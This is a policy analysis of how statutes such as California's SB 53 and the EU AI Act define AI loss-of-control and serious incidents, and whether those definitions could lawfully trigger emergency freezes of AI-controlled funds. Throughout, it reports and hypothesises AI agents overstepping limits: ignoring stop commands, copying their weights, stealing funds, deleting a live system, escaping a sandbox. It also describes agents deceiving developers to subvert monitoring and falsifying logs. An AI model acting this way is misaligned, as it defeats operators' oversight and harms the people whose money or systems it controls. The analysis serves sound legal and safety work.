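# Defining an AI loss-of-control event in law, so that it can trigger and limit an emergency freeze on funds

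## What a trigger must do, and what "loss of control" means

An emergency power lets a government act faster or more intrusively than ordinary law allows, but only if certain facts exist. Governments use such powers in floods, epidemics, financial panics and conflicts with other states. Legislators in several places have begun to write emergency powers for artificial intelligence, or at least the definitions those powers would need. One situation they have in mind is "loss of control", in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

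Some AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through software tools with little supervision, can already spend money. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. AI-controlled funds are money or digital assets that an AI system can move without a person approving each transfer. A freeze is an order that stops assets from moving without changing who owns them. If an agent with money in its account escaped its operator's control, a freeze could stop it from renting computers or paying people to help it. Under a broad enough statute, a freeze could also lock the account of a business whose software had merely malfunctioned, or of someone the government disliked.

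### The parts of an emergency power

Most emergency powers have five parts, though statutes name them differently. The predicate, or trigger, is the set of facts the law requires before anyone may use the power. The determination is the official finding that those facts exist. The certifier is whoever makes or confirms that finding, and the standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. The order is what the government then does, in this case telling banks and crypto exchanges to hold certain assets. Review is the check by a court, a legislature or an independent body. Expiry is the date the order lapses unless someone renews it.

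Suppose a statute allowed a seven-day freeze where "an AI system is moving funds after its operator has tried and failed to stop it". A company tells the responsible agency that its AI purchasing agent is still paying invoices two hours after staff revoked its access. The agency checks the logs and determines that the statute's test is met. Two banks then receive the freeze order, a judge reviews it on day three, and the freeze ends on day seven.

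If "a serious AI incident" replaced the quoted words and nothing else changed, the judge would still hold a hearing on day three but would have very little to test, because almost any malfunction is arguably serious to somebody. On day seven the agency could renew the order, since the incident would arguably still be going on. The order could also reach more accounts, because "connected with the incident" would cover more of them. Review, expiry and scope are only as strict as the predicate they refer back to, so the predicate does the most to limit the power. A short deadline and a good judge still help, but the predicate is where stretch starts, meaning the use of a power on facts that its drafters did not have in mind but its wording allows.

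### Starting a report and starting a freeze

Many definitions of AI incidents exist to establish when a company must notify a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice, discussed below, comes with such reporting duties. A needless report wastes some staff time, but a needless freeze stops wages, supplier payments and trades due to settle that afternoon, and much of the harm falls on people who had nothing to do with the AI system.

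A rough decision rule shows how far apart the two bars should be. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is genuine, *L* the loss that prompt action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting makes sense when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). Take an invented case with *L* at $10 million. If a needless report costs $10,000, reporting is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%. If a needless week-long freeze costs $5 million, the probability has to exceed one third. Shorten the freeze to a few hours, so that a mistake costs $200,000, and the bar drops to about 2%. (This ignores a lot, including the harm that even a justified freeze does to bystanders.)

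So a definition that works well for reports can work very badly as a trigger for a freeze. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines loss of control with a list, quoted in full by Stix and colleagues, in which meeting any one item is enough. One item is a system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", and only the last item mentions harm to humanity. The bill uses the definition to set what the US Department of Energy must evaluate, and its breadth does little harm there. It would be too broad to trigger a freeze, because a chatbot that ignored its style guide would meet it.

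*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven warning signs, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised resource acquisition, which covers gaining permissions or outside resources. It reports that all seven have already appeared across experiments, academic research and live deployments. An official who could freeze funds on any one of them could therefore do so more or less at will. The paper's scale of warning levels, from 0 to 5, is more useful here. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research settings or controlled tests, which might justify a report. At level 5, corrective measures have failed and there is harm at scale, which would justify a freeze, though it might well come too late.

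The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act on thin evidence may do harm, while those who wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a partial way out by separating two kinds of response. For accidental loss of control, such as automated systems interacting faster than people can supervise them, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic halts with a quick reset, like those on stock exchanges. For a system that works against its operators, he recommends graduated steps that someone has to authorise. But during an event, nobody may know which kind they are facing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, but a predicate has to deal with both.

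### Rules and standards

A legislature can write a trigger as a rule or as a standard. A rule depends on fixed facts that anyone with the records can check, such as whether an AI system moved more than $10 million in the 24 hours after its operator revoked its access. A standard uses words that require judgment, such as "serious" or "imminent", and officials and courts decide what they mean case by case.

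Rules are easy to apply but hard to write, because the drafter has to guess at future cases and will get some wrong in both directions. The $10 million rule catches a harmless payroll run that went ahead because the revocation message got lost, and misses an agent that moves $9 million. A published figure also shows anyone who wants to avoid the rule, possibly including the AI system, where to stop. And for some facts, nobody knows the right figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is still difficult to assess the thresholds at which a model would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory mitigation. That difficulty is a good argument against a rule based on what a model is *capable* of, but a much weaker one against a rule based on what a system did with a bank account.

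Standards are easy to write but hard to apply in an emergency. An official with half the facts has to decide what "serious" means, the account holder cannot know in advance whether the standard covers him, and a court will often hesitate to second-guess a judgment made under pressure. But standards are good at covering cases that nobody foresaw.

A predicate can contain both a rule and a standard. If the law requires both the fixed fact and seriousness, the standard can only narrow the power. If either is enough, the rule doesn't limit the power, because seriousness alone can trigger a freeze.

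### Three general definitions

"Loss of control" is a loose standard. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often leaves "control" undefined. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports that some writers treat the loss as a harm in its own right, while more treat it as a hazard, a state of affairs that may lead to harm. An emergency freeze needs the hazard view, because it is meant to take effect before the money is gone.

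The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its 2025 edition defined loss of control as a situation where general-purpose AI systems are running "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path" to regaining control. The 2026 edition replaces "no clear path" with the condition that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps "no clear path", so both versions are in use.

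On the day, an official could establish from timestamped records that the operator sent a stop command and the system kept running, or that copies of it had appeared on servers where nobody had authorised them. Showing that the system was not under the control of "anyone" would be harder, because the official would have to rule out the developer, the cloud provider, the bank and whoever might have set it running on purpose. The words about regaining control are a forecast, which people can test by trying to regain it.

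A further problem is specific to freezes. If a bank can hold the system's money, somebody still has some control over the system, and the account holder's lawyer will argue that a path to regaining control exists and the predicate is not met. The 2026 wording helps a little, since regaining control may be possible but still "extremely costly". Gruetzemacher builds on this distinction, planning a response only for the "extremely costly" cases and treating the "impossible" ones as something to prevent. A freeze also belongs with the costly cases, but neither he nor the definition quantifies "extremely".

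The two documents also differ on passive loss of control. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate says this occurs when people stop exercising proper oversight because an AI system's decisions are too opaque, complex or fast, or because they trust automation too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes passively ceding control in its definition. The 2026 Safety Report confines its chapter to active loss, where the system undermines control. The narrower definition seems better for a freeze, because passive loss rarely happens on an identifiable day, and a definition that included it would cover any firm that lets software pay its suppliers and no longer checks the output.

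The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU AI Act, sets a much lower bar. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, and does not mention recovery. Strictly, this defines a risk rather than an event, so a drafter who borrowed it would have to change it before anyone could certify that a loss of control had happened.

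For an official, "shut down" is the best phrase in any of these definitions, because someone can try it and record the result. "Modify" is nearly as good. "Reliably direct" is harder to apply, because reliability is a property of many attempts and the official may have only one failure to look at on the day. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. On a literal reading of the phrase, people lost the ability to reliably direct the agent.

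Stix and colleagues discuss similar cases, including Operator's purchase, and argue that the Code's drafters cannot have meant them. None of the concrete scenarios they found in the literature is that small, and the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market. The argument from the Code's text is decent, but the one from the literature would not restrain an official who wanted to use the power, since he would read the legal text and not the 130 works that Stix and colleagues reviewed. And if a drafter copied the sentence from the Code into a freezing statute, the statute would lack the systemic-risk qualification.

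Apollo proposes grading events by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). This gives three bands. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control causes maximal and permanent harm, with human extinction as the main example. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. That figure adjusts for inflation the $1 billion threshold at which a 2011 US risk assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

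This helps to sort scenarios, and Stix and colleagues say plainly that the boundaries are not exact. But a drafter should be wary of the $1.4 billion threshold. The same 2011 assessment used $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and Stix and colleagues took the highest figure available. Only 12 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios in their review were concrete enough to price, and the least costly came to roughly $30 billion, so the data give no reason to prefer a line at $1.4 billion to one at $10 billion. They also used a single dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so the two axes are in practice one.

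During an event, an official could see at least part of persistence, namely whether the system is still acting after people have tried to stop it and whether the damage is still spreading. The total losses become clear only weeks or months later. An agent that has just emptied an account looks the same whether the event will prove to be a deviation or the start of something far worse. The Apollo paper largely acknowledges this when it calls loss of control a "creeping problem" in which the moment of loss may be hard to pinpoint. A drafter can't use the strict band as a trigger because nobody would be left to order the freeze.

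The certifier may not have access even to the facts that exist on the day. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave. They rate unexpected outside connections or copying across infrastructure as highly valuable evidence, and rate the feasibility of obtaining it as low for outsiders and high for someone with regulatory access. Companies hold many of the most informative traces, such as internal logs. The researchers conclude that no one can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from open sources alone. When they wrote, in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case to test their methods on. A certifier without a right to the logs would have to rely on the developer's account.

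### Six questions for any definition

Each statute, bill and precedent answers the following questions in its own way, and any gap in the answers leaves room to extend the power.

1. Which system? The law might cover any software, any AI system, or only a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually identify by training compute or cost. A simple trading bot can drain an account too.
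2. What conduct? Ignoring a stop command is something a person can check. "Behaving unpredictably" is not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds a caution: people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system gaining any, so a predicate that required a takeover would miss cases.
3. What harm? A harm threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the sum of damage, that an event must reach to count. The drafter also has to choose between harm that has happened and harm that is likely.
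4. What causal link? The system's conduct has to be connected to the harm, and for a freeze the system has to be connected to the particular funds as well.
5. What exclusions? The obvious candidate is a testing exclusion, a clause that leaves out behaviour seen during evaluations. Ordinary software faults and human fraud with AI tools are others.
6. Who decides, and on what proof? The same words give a very different power to a minister acting on suspicion and to a judge who has seen the logs.

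## California's "critical safety incident"

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already makes loss of control of an AI model a reportable event. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 29, 2025. The official version is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code lists four kinds of event, any one of which counts as a critical safety incident.

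1. The weights limb covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying out), if death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces.
2. The catastrophe limb covers harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", a term with its own long definition.
3. The loss-of-control limb covers loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury.
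4. The deception limb covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

Anyone relying on this definition should read the statute itself, because summaries of it, including official ones, are often wrong. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for an August 2026 legislative hearing, describes a duty to report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. This omits the deception limb, which requires no harm. The paper also presents the law as applying to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but every frontier developer must report incidents. Mission Local, a news outlet, described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside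 an evaluation, but only the deception limb has such a condition, and it is narrower than that.

### Loss of control without a definition

The act defines "deploy", "property" and "model weight", but not "loss of control", so it is unclear whose control has to fail, for how long, or whether anyone must have tried to stop the model. The closest it comes is in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A court might treat the two phrases as equivalent. It might also infer from the different wording that the legislature meant different things, since evasion is an act by the model, while people can lose control of a model through their own mistakes. The phrase "developer or user" suggests that evading either one's control is enough, which is a much lower threshold than "outside of anyone's control" in the International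 AI Safety Report.

The vagueness does limited harm in California because the injury requirement mainly determines which incidents count. That requirement has odd results, though, since a minor injury to one person is enough. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot stopped obeying commands and the robot broke a worker's wrist, the developer would probably have to report it. But the loss-of-control part of the definition would not apply if the same model moved $900 million out of the warehouse company's accounts and hurt nobody.

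The weights limb also applies only after somebody is hurt. It doesn't specify who does the copying, so it could cover a human thief or a model that copies itself to outside servers. A model that has just copied itself somewhere its developer cannot reach, and now needs money to rent computers, is close to the situation a freeze exists for, but under this limb it would not yet be an incident.

The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. It encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require them to. The threshold works reasonably well for deciding which companies must report, because developers know how much computing they used in training. But an official looking at a suspicious series of bank transfers would often not know which model was behind them, let alone how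 much computing was used to train it.

### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

The catastrophe limb depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which has three parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use, storage or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to a large harm. The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage or losses exceed $1 billion. And it must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

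- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes information that is also publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares also doesn't count as property loss. But "property" includes intangible property, so there is a good argument that a theft of cryptocurrency counts.

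The two thresholds are alternatives, and nothing allows a shortfall on one to be made up from the other. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would miss both. (If it involved a loss of control that caused the deaths, the loss-of-control limb would catch it.)

The word "risk" would cause a problem for a drafter who wanted to reuse this definition as a trigger. The legislature defined something that might happen, then counted "harm resulting from" its materialisation as an incident. On the natural reading, a risk of a billion-dollar loss materialises when a billion dollars is lost. But a lawyer could argue that if a model was foreseeably capable of a billion-dollar theft and then stole $300 million, the catastrophic risk had begun to materialise and the $300 million was harm resulting from it. The act tells courts to construe it liberally to carry out its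 purposes, which helps that argument a little. I think the natural reading is better, but a freezing statute should not leave the point open.

Two other terms would cause trouble in an emergency. "Foreseeable" would require an official to find that people could have expected the risk, which has no bearing on whether money is leaving an account now. "Single incident" would lead to disputes over how many incidents had occurred. If an agent took $50 million from each of 30 companies over a month, the total would be $1.5 billion, but the account holder's lawyer would describe 30 incidents, each far below the threshold.

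### A theft of $200 million

Suppose an AI agent built on a frontier model has access to a company's treasury account. Overnight, it transfers $200 million to digital wallets that only it can operate and ignores the company's commands to stop, but nobody is hurt.

The loss-of-control limb does not cover that case, even though most people would call it a loss of control, because there is no death or bodily injury. The weights limb has the same requirement, so it would not apply even if the agent also copied its own weights to another server. The catastrophe limb, on its natural reading, does not apply because the loss is $800 million too small. That leaves the deception limb, which applies only if the agent deceived the model's developer along the way. Lying to the company that owned the money, or to its bank, would not be enough.

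If the sum were instead $1.2 billion, taken in one night, the catastrophe limb may apply, since theft with no meaningful human oversight is one of the listed kinds of conduct. Someone would still have to decide whether this was theft. Theft ordinarily requires an intention to keep what belongs to someone else. The act's test is whether the conduct would have been a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", but it does not specify what intention to attribute to that human. A software fault that sent $1.2 billion to the wrong accounts would probably not qualify. The oversight condition could also be disputed. If an engineer watched the transfers but could not stop them, a lawyer could argue that there was human oversight, even though it was ineffective. The separate category for evading control would probably cover that case, because it has no oversight condition and doesn't require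 a crime.

A very large theft can therefore meet the definition, but only once the loss exceeds $1 billion. That may be tolerable for a reporting requirement. But a freeze with the same threshold could not protect the first $1 billion, and an official who acted early enough to keep the loss below the threshold would have acted without legal authority.

The definition is even harder to apply to a system that steals nothing. An agent that has escaped its operator might pay for its servers with money it earned by doing online work. There is no victim and no property loss, so the dollar threshold is not met, however much money the agent controls.

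### Deceiving the developer

The deception limb is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and does so in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The testing exclusion covers only tests designed to see whether a model will lie to its developer. Developers run these tests regularly, and a law that made them report every lie the tests elicited would discourage testing. The exclusion doesn't cover deception that turns up unexpectedly in an evaluation of something else, such as coding or hacking skill, or that occurs during training or the developer's own internal use of the model. A drafter could use this wording for a freeze with little change, since money can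 leave a real account during a test that was supposed to be sealed off.

The condition about increased risk is much harder to apply. It doesn't identify a baseline, so the increase could be over the developer's last risk assessment, the previous model, or what staff believed the day before. Anyone applying it must also judge whether the risk is foreseeable and material, as a catastrophic risk must be, as well as whether it has increased. A coding agent that falsifies a log to hide a test it skipped has deceived its developer and defeated some monitoring, but the developer could reasonably conclude that the chance of 50 deaths had hardly changed. The case for reporting would be much stronger if an agent switched off its monitoring and then collected passwords to a payment system, though competent reviewers could still disagree.

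For a freeze, the useful part of this limb is subverting controls, which investigators can sometimes establish from logs. The forecast of catastrophe would give an official too much discretion. The restriction to deception of the developer is too narrow, because an agent that deceives the bank holding the money, or the customer running the agent, is at least as relevant to a freeze.

### How money dropped out

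An earlier version of the bill would have covered the $200 million theft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated July 16, describes the text at that time. Loss of control counted if it caused death, bodily injury, or "damage to rights in money or property". Unauthorised access to weights and deception of the developer counted even if they caused no harm, and the condition about increased risk did not yet apply to deception.

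By September the legislature had narrowed all three. The act also contains a second, different definition of "critical safety incident" in its whistleblower provisions, which Public.Law reproduces in *Labor Code section 1107*.

| | Bill in July 2025 | Enacted, for reports | Enacted, for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models | Frontier models | Foundation models |
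| Weights | No harm needed | Death or bodily injury | Death, bodily injury or property loss |
| Catastrophe | More than 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Loss of control | Death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | No risk condition | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Materially increased catastrophic risk |

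The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50, which broadened the definition, but the rest of "catastrophic risk" became narrower. The July text counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have included the 30 thefts of $50 million. The final text counts only harm from a single incident. The July text also covered crimes that a model committed with "limited human intervention", while the final text covers them only if the model acted without meaningful oversight.

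The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), dated September 11, lists the changes as addressing "opposition concerns". One change limits some incident categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The analysis gives no separate reason for removing money from the loss-of-control limb. Its commentary still describes the $1 billion threshold in the old wording about rights in money or property, which differs slightly from the final text.

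The analysis reprints objections from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They argued that developers may not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should have 60 days to correct a violation. They also asked for a bright line showing which activities the whistleblower provisions covered. Actual injury is a fairly bright line, so the change is consistent with their general complaint, but any link between the two is an inference. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

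The July wording seems better for a reporting duty. Reporting is a small burden, and a developer that has lost control of a model and caused a nine-figure loss should have to tell someone. But the wording would have been far too broad as a trigger for a freeze, because it had no minimum sum. An agent that bought its user the wrong $40 train ticket could have met it, if an official was willing to call that a loss of control. The legislature later removed monetary loss from that limb entirely, without ever trying a minimum sum.

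### Who decides

The developer is the first, and often the only, party to judge whether a critical safety incident has occurred. It must report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, so the deadline does not start if the developer fails to notice the incident or decides that it does not qualify. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

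The 24-hour rule does not apply to purely financial harm. If an agent were halfway through a $2 billion theft that physically endangered nobody, the developer would still have 15 days to report it, even though digital assets can change hands many times in an afternoon.

The report contains the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later, which partly answers the trade groups' complaint about missing facts. The report doesn't have to include logs or identify any accounts. A judge with only that document would have the developer's opinion that the incident met the definition and very little to check it with.

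The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, and it may review reports from the public. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The act gives it no power to order a developer to shut down a model, or a bank to hold funds. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The committee's July amendments to SB 53 would only have required developers to disclose whether they could do so, but the enacted text omits this requirement.

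Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and only against a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer must report but faces no civil penalty under the act for failing to. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Those sources can work for punishing a company a year later, but they are a poor basis for an emergency order.

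### Filings and proposed changes in 2026

Developers and the public can now file reports confidentially through a portal linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The page has no count of filings and no regulations. The act exempts the reports from public records requests, and the office's anonymised annual summaries do not begin until January 1, 2027. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether developers filed many reports in 2026 or none.

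At the August 2026 hearing, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at the same hearing that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reported that the law did not require one.

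SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not have to consider "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". A Newsom spokesperson told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is true of only part of it. The public also could not use the review to respond to the summer's events, because the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page accepted comments only until June 1, 2026.

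According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposed in August 2026 that developers should have to monitor models under training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". It described these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover incidents that happen during tests and those that have not yet hurt anyone. But because it concerns confidential information, it might not cover an agent that took money without exposing any data.

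*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The report treats SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. On that view, the narrow definition is a drawback, because developers do not have to report events outside it to the state, and legislators would learn from those events where to set a better threshold.

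### New York and Illinois

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups SB 53 with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act differs most clearly from California's bill in how quickly developers must report an incident. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared the two bills in September 2025, the RAISE Act gave developers 72 hours, against California's 15 days. Its penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations, against California's $1 million. The committee found that the two bills defined risks and critical incidents "similarly".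 However, it reviewed the version that New York's legislature first passed, which was later amended, so its finding is weak evidence about the wording now in force there.

Illinois's SB 315 takes the same general approach, but that similarity doesn't establish which losses count as an incident. Even within California's act, the two definitions of "critical safety incident" share most of their words, but only one counts property loss after a theft of weights. Anyone borrowing from the New York or Illinois text for a freeze would need to compare the loss-of-control clauses word by word, especially to see whether a purely financial loss is enough. A shorter reporting deadline like New York's would give earlier notice, but only of events the definition covers.

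## The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act comes closer than California's law to covering a purely financial loss, but its definition of a "serious incident" does not mention loss of control. Article 3(49), as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), treats an incident or malfunction involving an AI system as serious if it "directly or indirectly" causes one of four results.

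1. The health limb covers a person's death or serious harm to a person's health.
2. The infrastructure limb covers a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible.
3. The rights limb covers infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights".
4. The property limb covers serious harm to property or the environment.

Nearly all of the definition's limits come from the four results, because the words before them exclude very little. The act does not define "incident". The Commission, the EU's executive, treats any function that does not perform as intended as a malfunction, and its examples include temporary downtime, a significant drop in accuracy and "unexpected system behaviour".

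Suppose an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and ignores its operator's command to stop, but has not yet hurt anyone or damaged anything. On the Commission's reading, the agent has malfunctioned, but there is no serious incident because none of the four results has followed. Now suppose an ordinary software bug makes an AI system switch off the cooling in a warehouse, which ruins a stock of vaccines. That probably counts as serious harm to property, and therefore as a serious incident, even though the staff can turn the system off at any time.

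This definition is defensible for a reporting law, since a regulator looking for harmful patterns needs to hear about the vaccines. As a trigger for a freeze, it would be both too broad and too late. Freezing the warehouse's bank account would do nothing for the vaccines, and a freeze against the agent would be most useful before any of the results had happened, when the definition would not yet apply.

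The rights limb might catch some rogue systems earlier. An agent that broke into other people's computers and read their files would probably infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the European Commission reads the limb to cover only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The word "serious" doesn't appear in the limb, but the Commission reads it in because authorities would otherwise receive reports that needed no action. The reasoning is sensible, but a law that lets officials hold people's money should state this threshold in its text rather than leave it to guidance.

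### What counts as serious

The act sets no minimum number of casualties or sum of money. For harm to health, the European Commission counts a life-threatening injury, a hospital stay or an impairment of a bodily function, even a temporary one. A broken wrist would probably meet both this test and California's, but a bruise might count only in California.

The draft is looser about infrastructure. A disruption can be serious if it causes "disruption in social and economic activities", which would describe most disruptions. The main limit is that the disruption must also be irreversible. One of the Commission's examples is the loss of essential records, including records of financial transactions, that nobody can reliably restore. An agent that corrupted a bank's ledger and its backups could meet that test.

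A freeze trigger that required irreversibility would come too late. The Commission partly addresses this problem for reports by saying that a provider unsure whether a disruption is irreversible should file an initial report anyway. If a statute also allowed a freeze when irreversibility was uncertain, the requirement would no longer limit the power to freeze funds, because almost nobody would be sure in the first hours.

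The Commission's draft test for property suits machines and buildings. Damage is serious if it leaves the property unusable for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive, but it "should in any case exceed 5%" of the purchase price. A delivery robot that crushed a €400 bicycle would arguably have caused serious harm. A fire that did €40 million of damage to a plant bought for €1 billion would not meet the test, because the damage is only 4% of the price. A footnote in the draft states that seriousness should generally take account of monetary value, which is hard to reconcile with either result.

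Money has no purchase price, so the 5% test does not work for the $200 million theft discussed under California's law. But the Commission also refers to property "loss", and the theft would probably count as serious harm to property because the owner can no longer use any of the stolen money. The Commission also considers permanence, including whether someone can restore the property to its former state. If a freeze held the money where it was, the owner's loss would look less permanent, and a lawyer could argue that, because the freeze worked, there had been no serious harm to justify it.

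### "Directly or indirectly"

Under the European Commission's "but for" test, a malfunction is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. Secondary effects also count. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system wrongly analyses a medical image, a doctor relies on the analysis, and the patient suffers harm. In another, a scoring system flags a borrower as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan.

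The phrase widens the definition so much because it covers cases where people make the final decision, as they do in both examples. Suppose a credit model wrongly rates a manufacturer as close to insolvency. The manufacturer's suppliers then demand cash in advance, and it closes because it cannot pay. The model indirectly led to the closure, but no AI system moved any money. If a freezing statute used the same phrase, an official could argue that the suppliers' accounts were connected with the incident.

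The Commission limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. This limit works well for hospitals and lenders, but its effect on a loss of control is unclear. If an agent keeps running after its operator has revoked its access, the provider could argue that nobody is using it for any purpose, so the harm falls outside the definition. A court might well answer that the agent's conduct followed from the operator's original, ordinary use. Still, the limit is a poor one to copy because it could exclude the clearest cases of lost control.

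Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft assumes a single system and a single occurrence, and so does not account for several AI systems acting together. Their counterexamples include the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and market value fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes, and pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices without explicit coordination.

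The "but for" test gives awkward answers in such cases. If ten trading agents cause a crash and any nine of them would have caused much the same crash, no single agent made the difference, unless "in its concrete form" means the exact timing and depth of the fall, in which case each of the ten did. An official could therefore use the test to justify freezing none of the ten accounts or all of them.

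### Deadlines and the evidence for a report

Article 3(49) only defines "serious incident". The duty to report one is in Article 73, which applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its intended purpose falls in one of eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists these areas, which include critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and essential services. An agent that manages a company's cash does not obviously belong in any of them, so the $200 million theft could be a serious incident that nobody had to report under Article 73.

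The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 73* sets three outer deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for an infrastructure incident, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states;
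- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for everything else.

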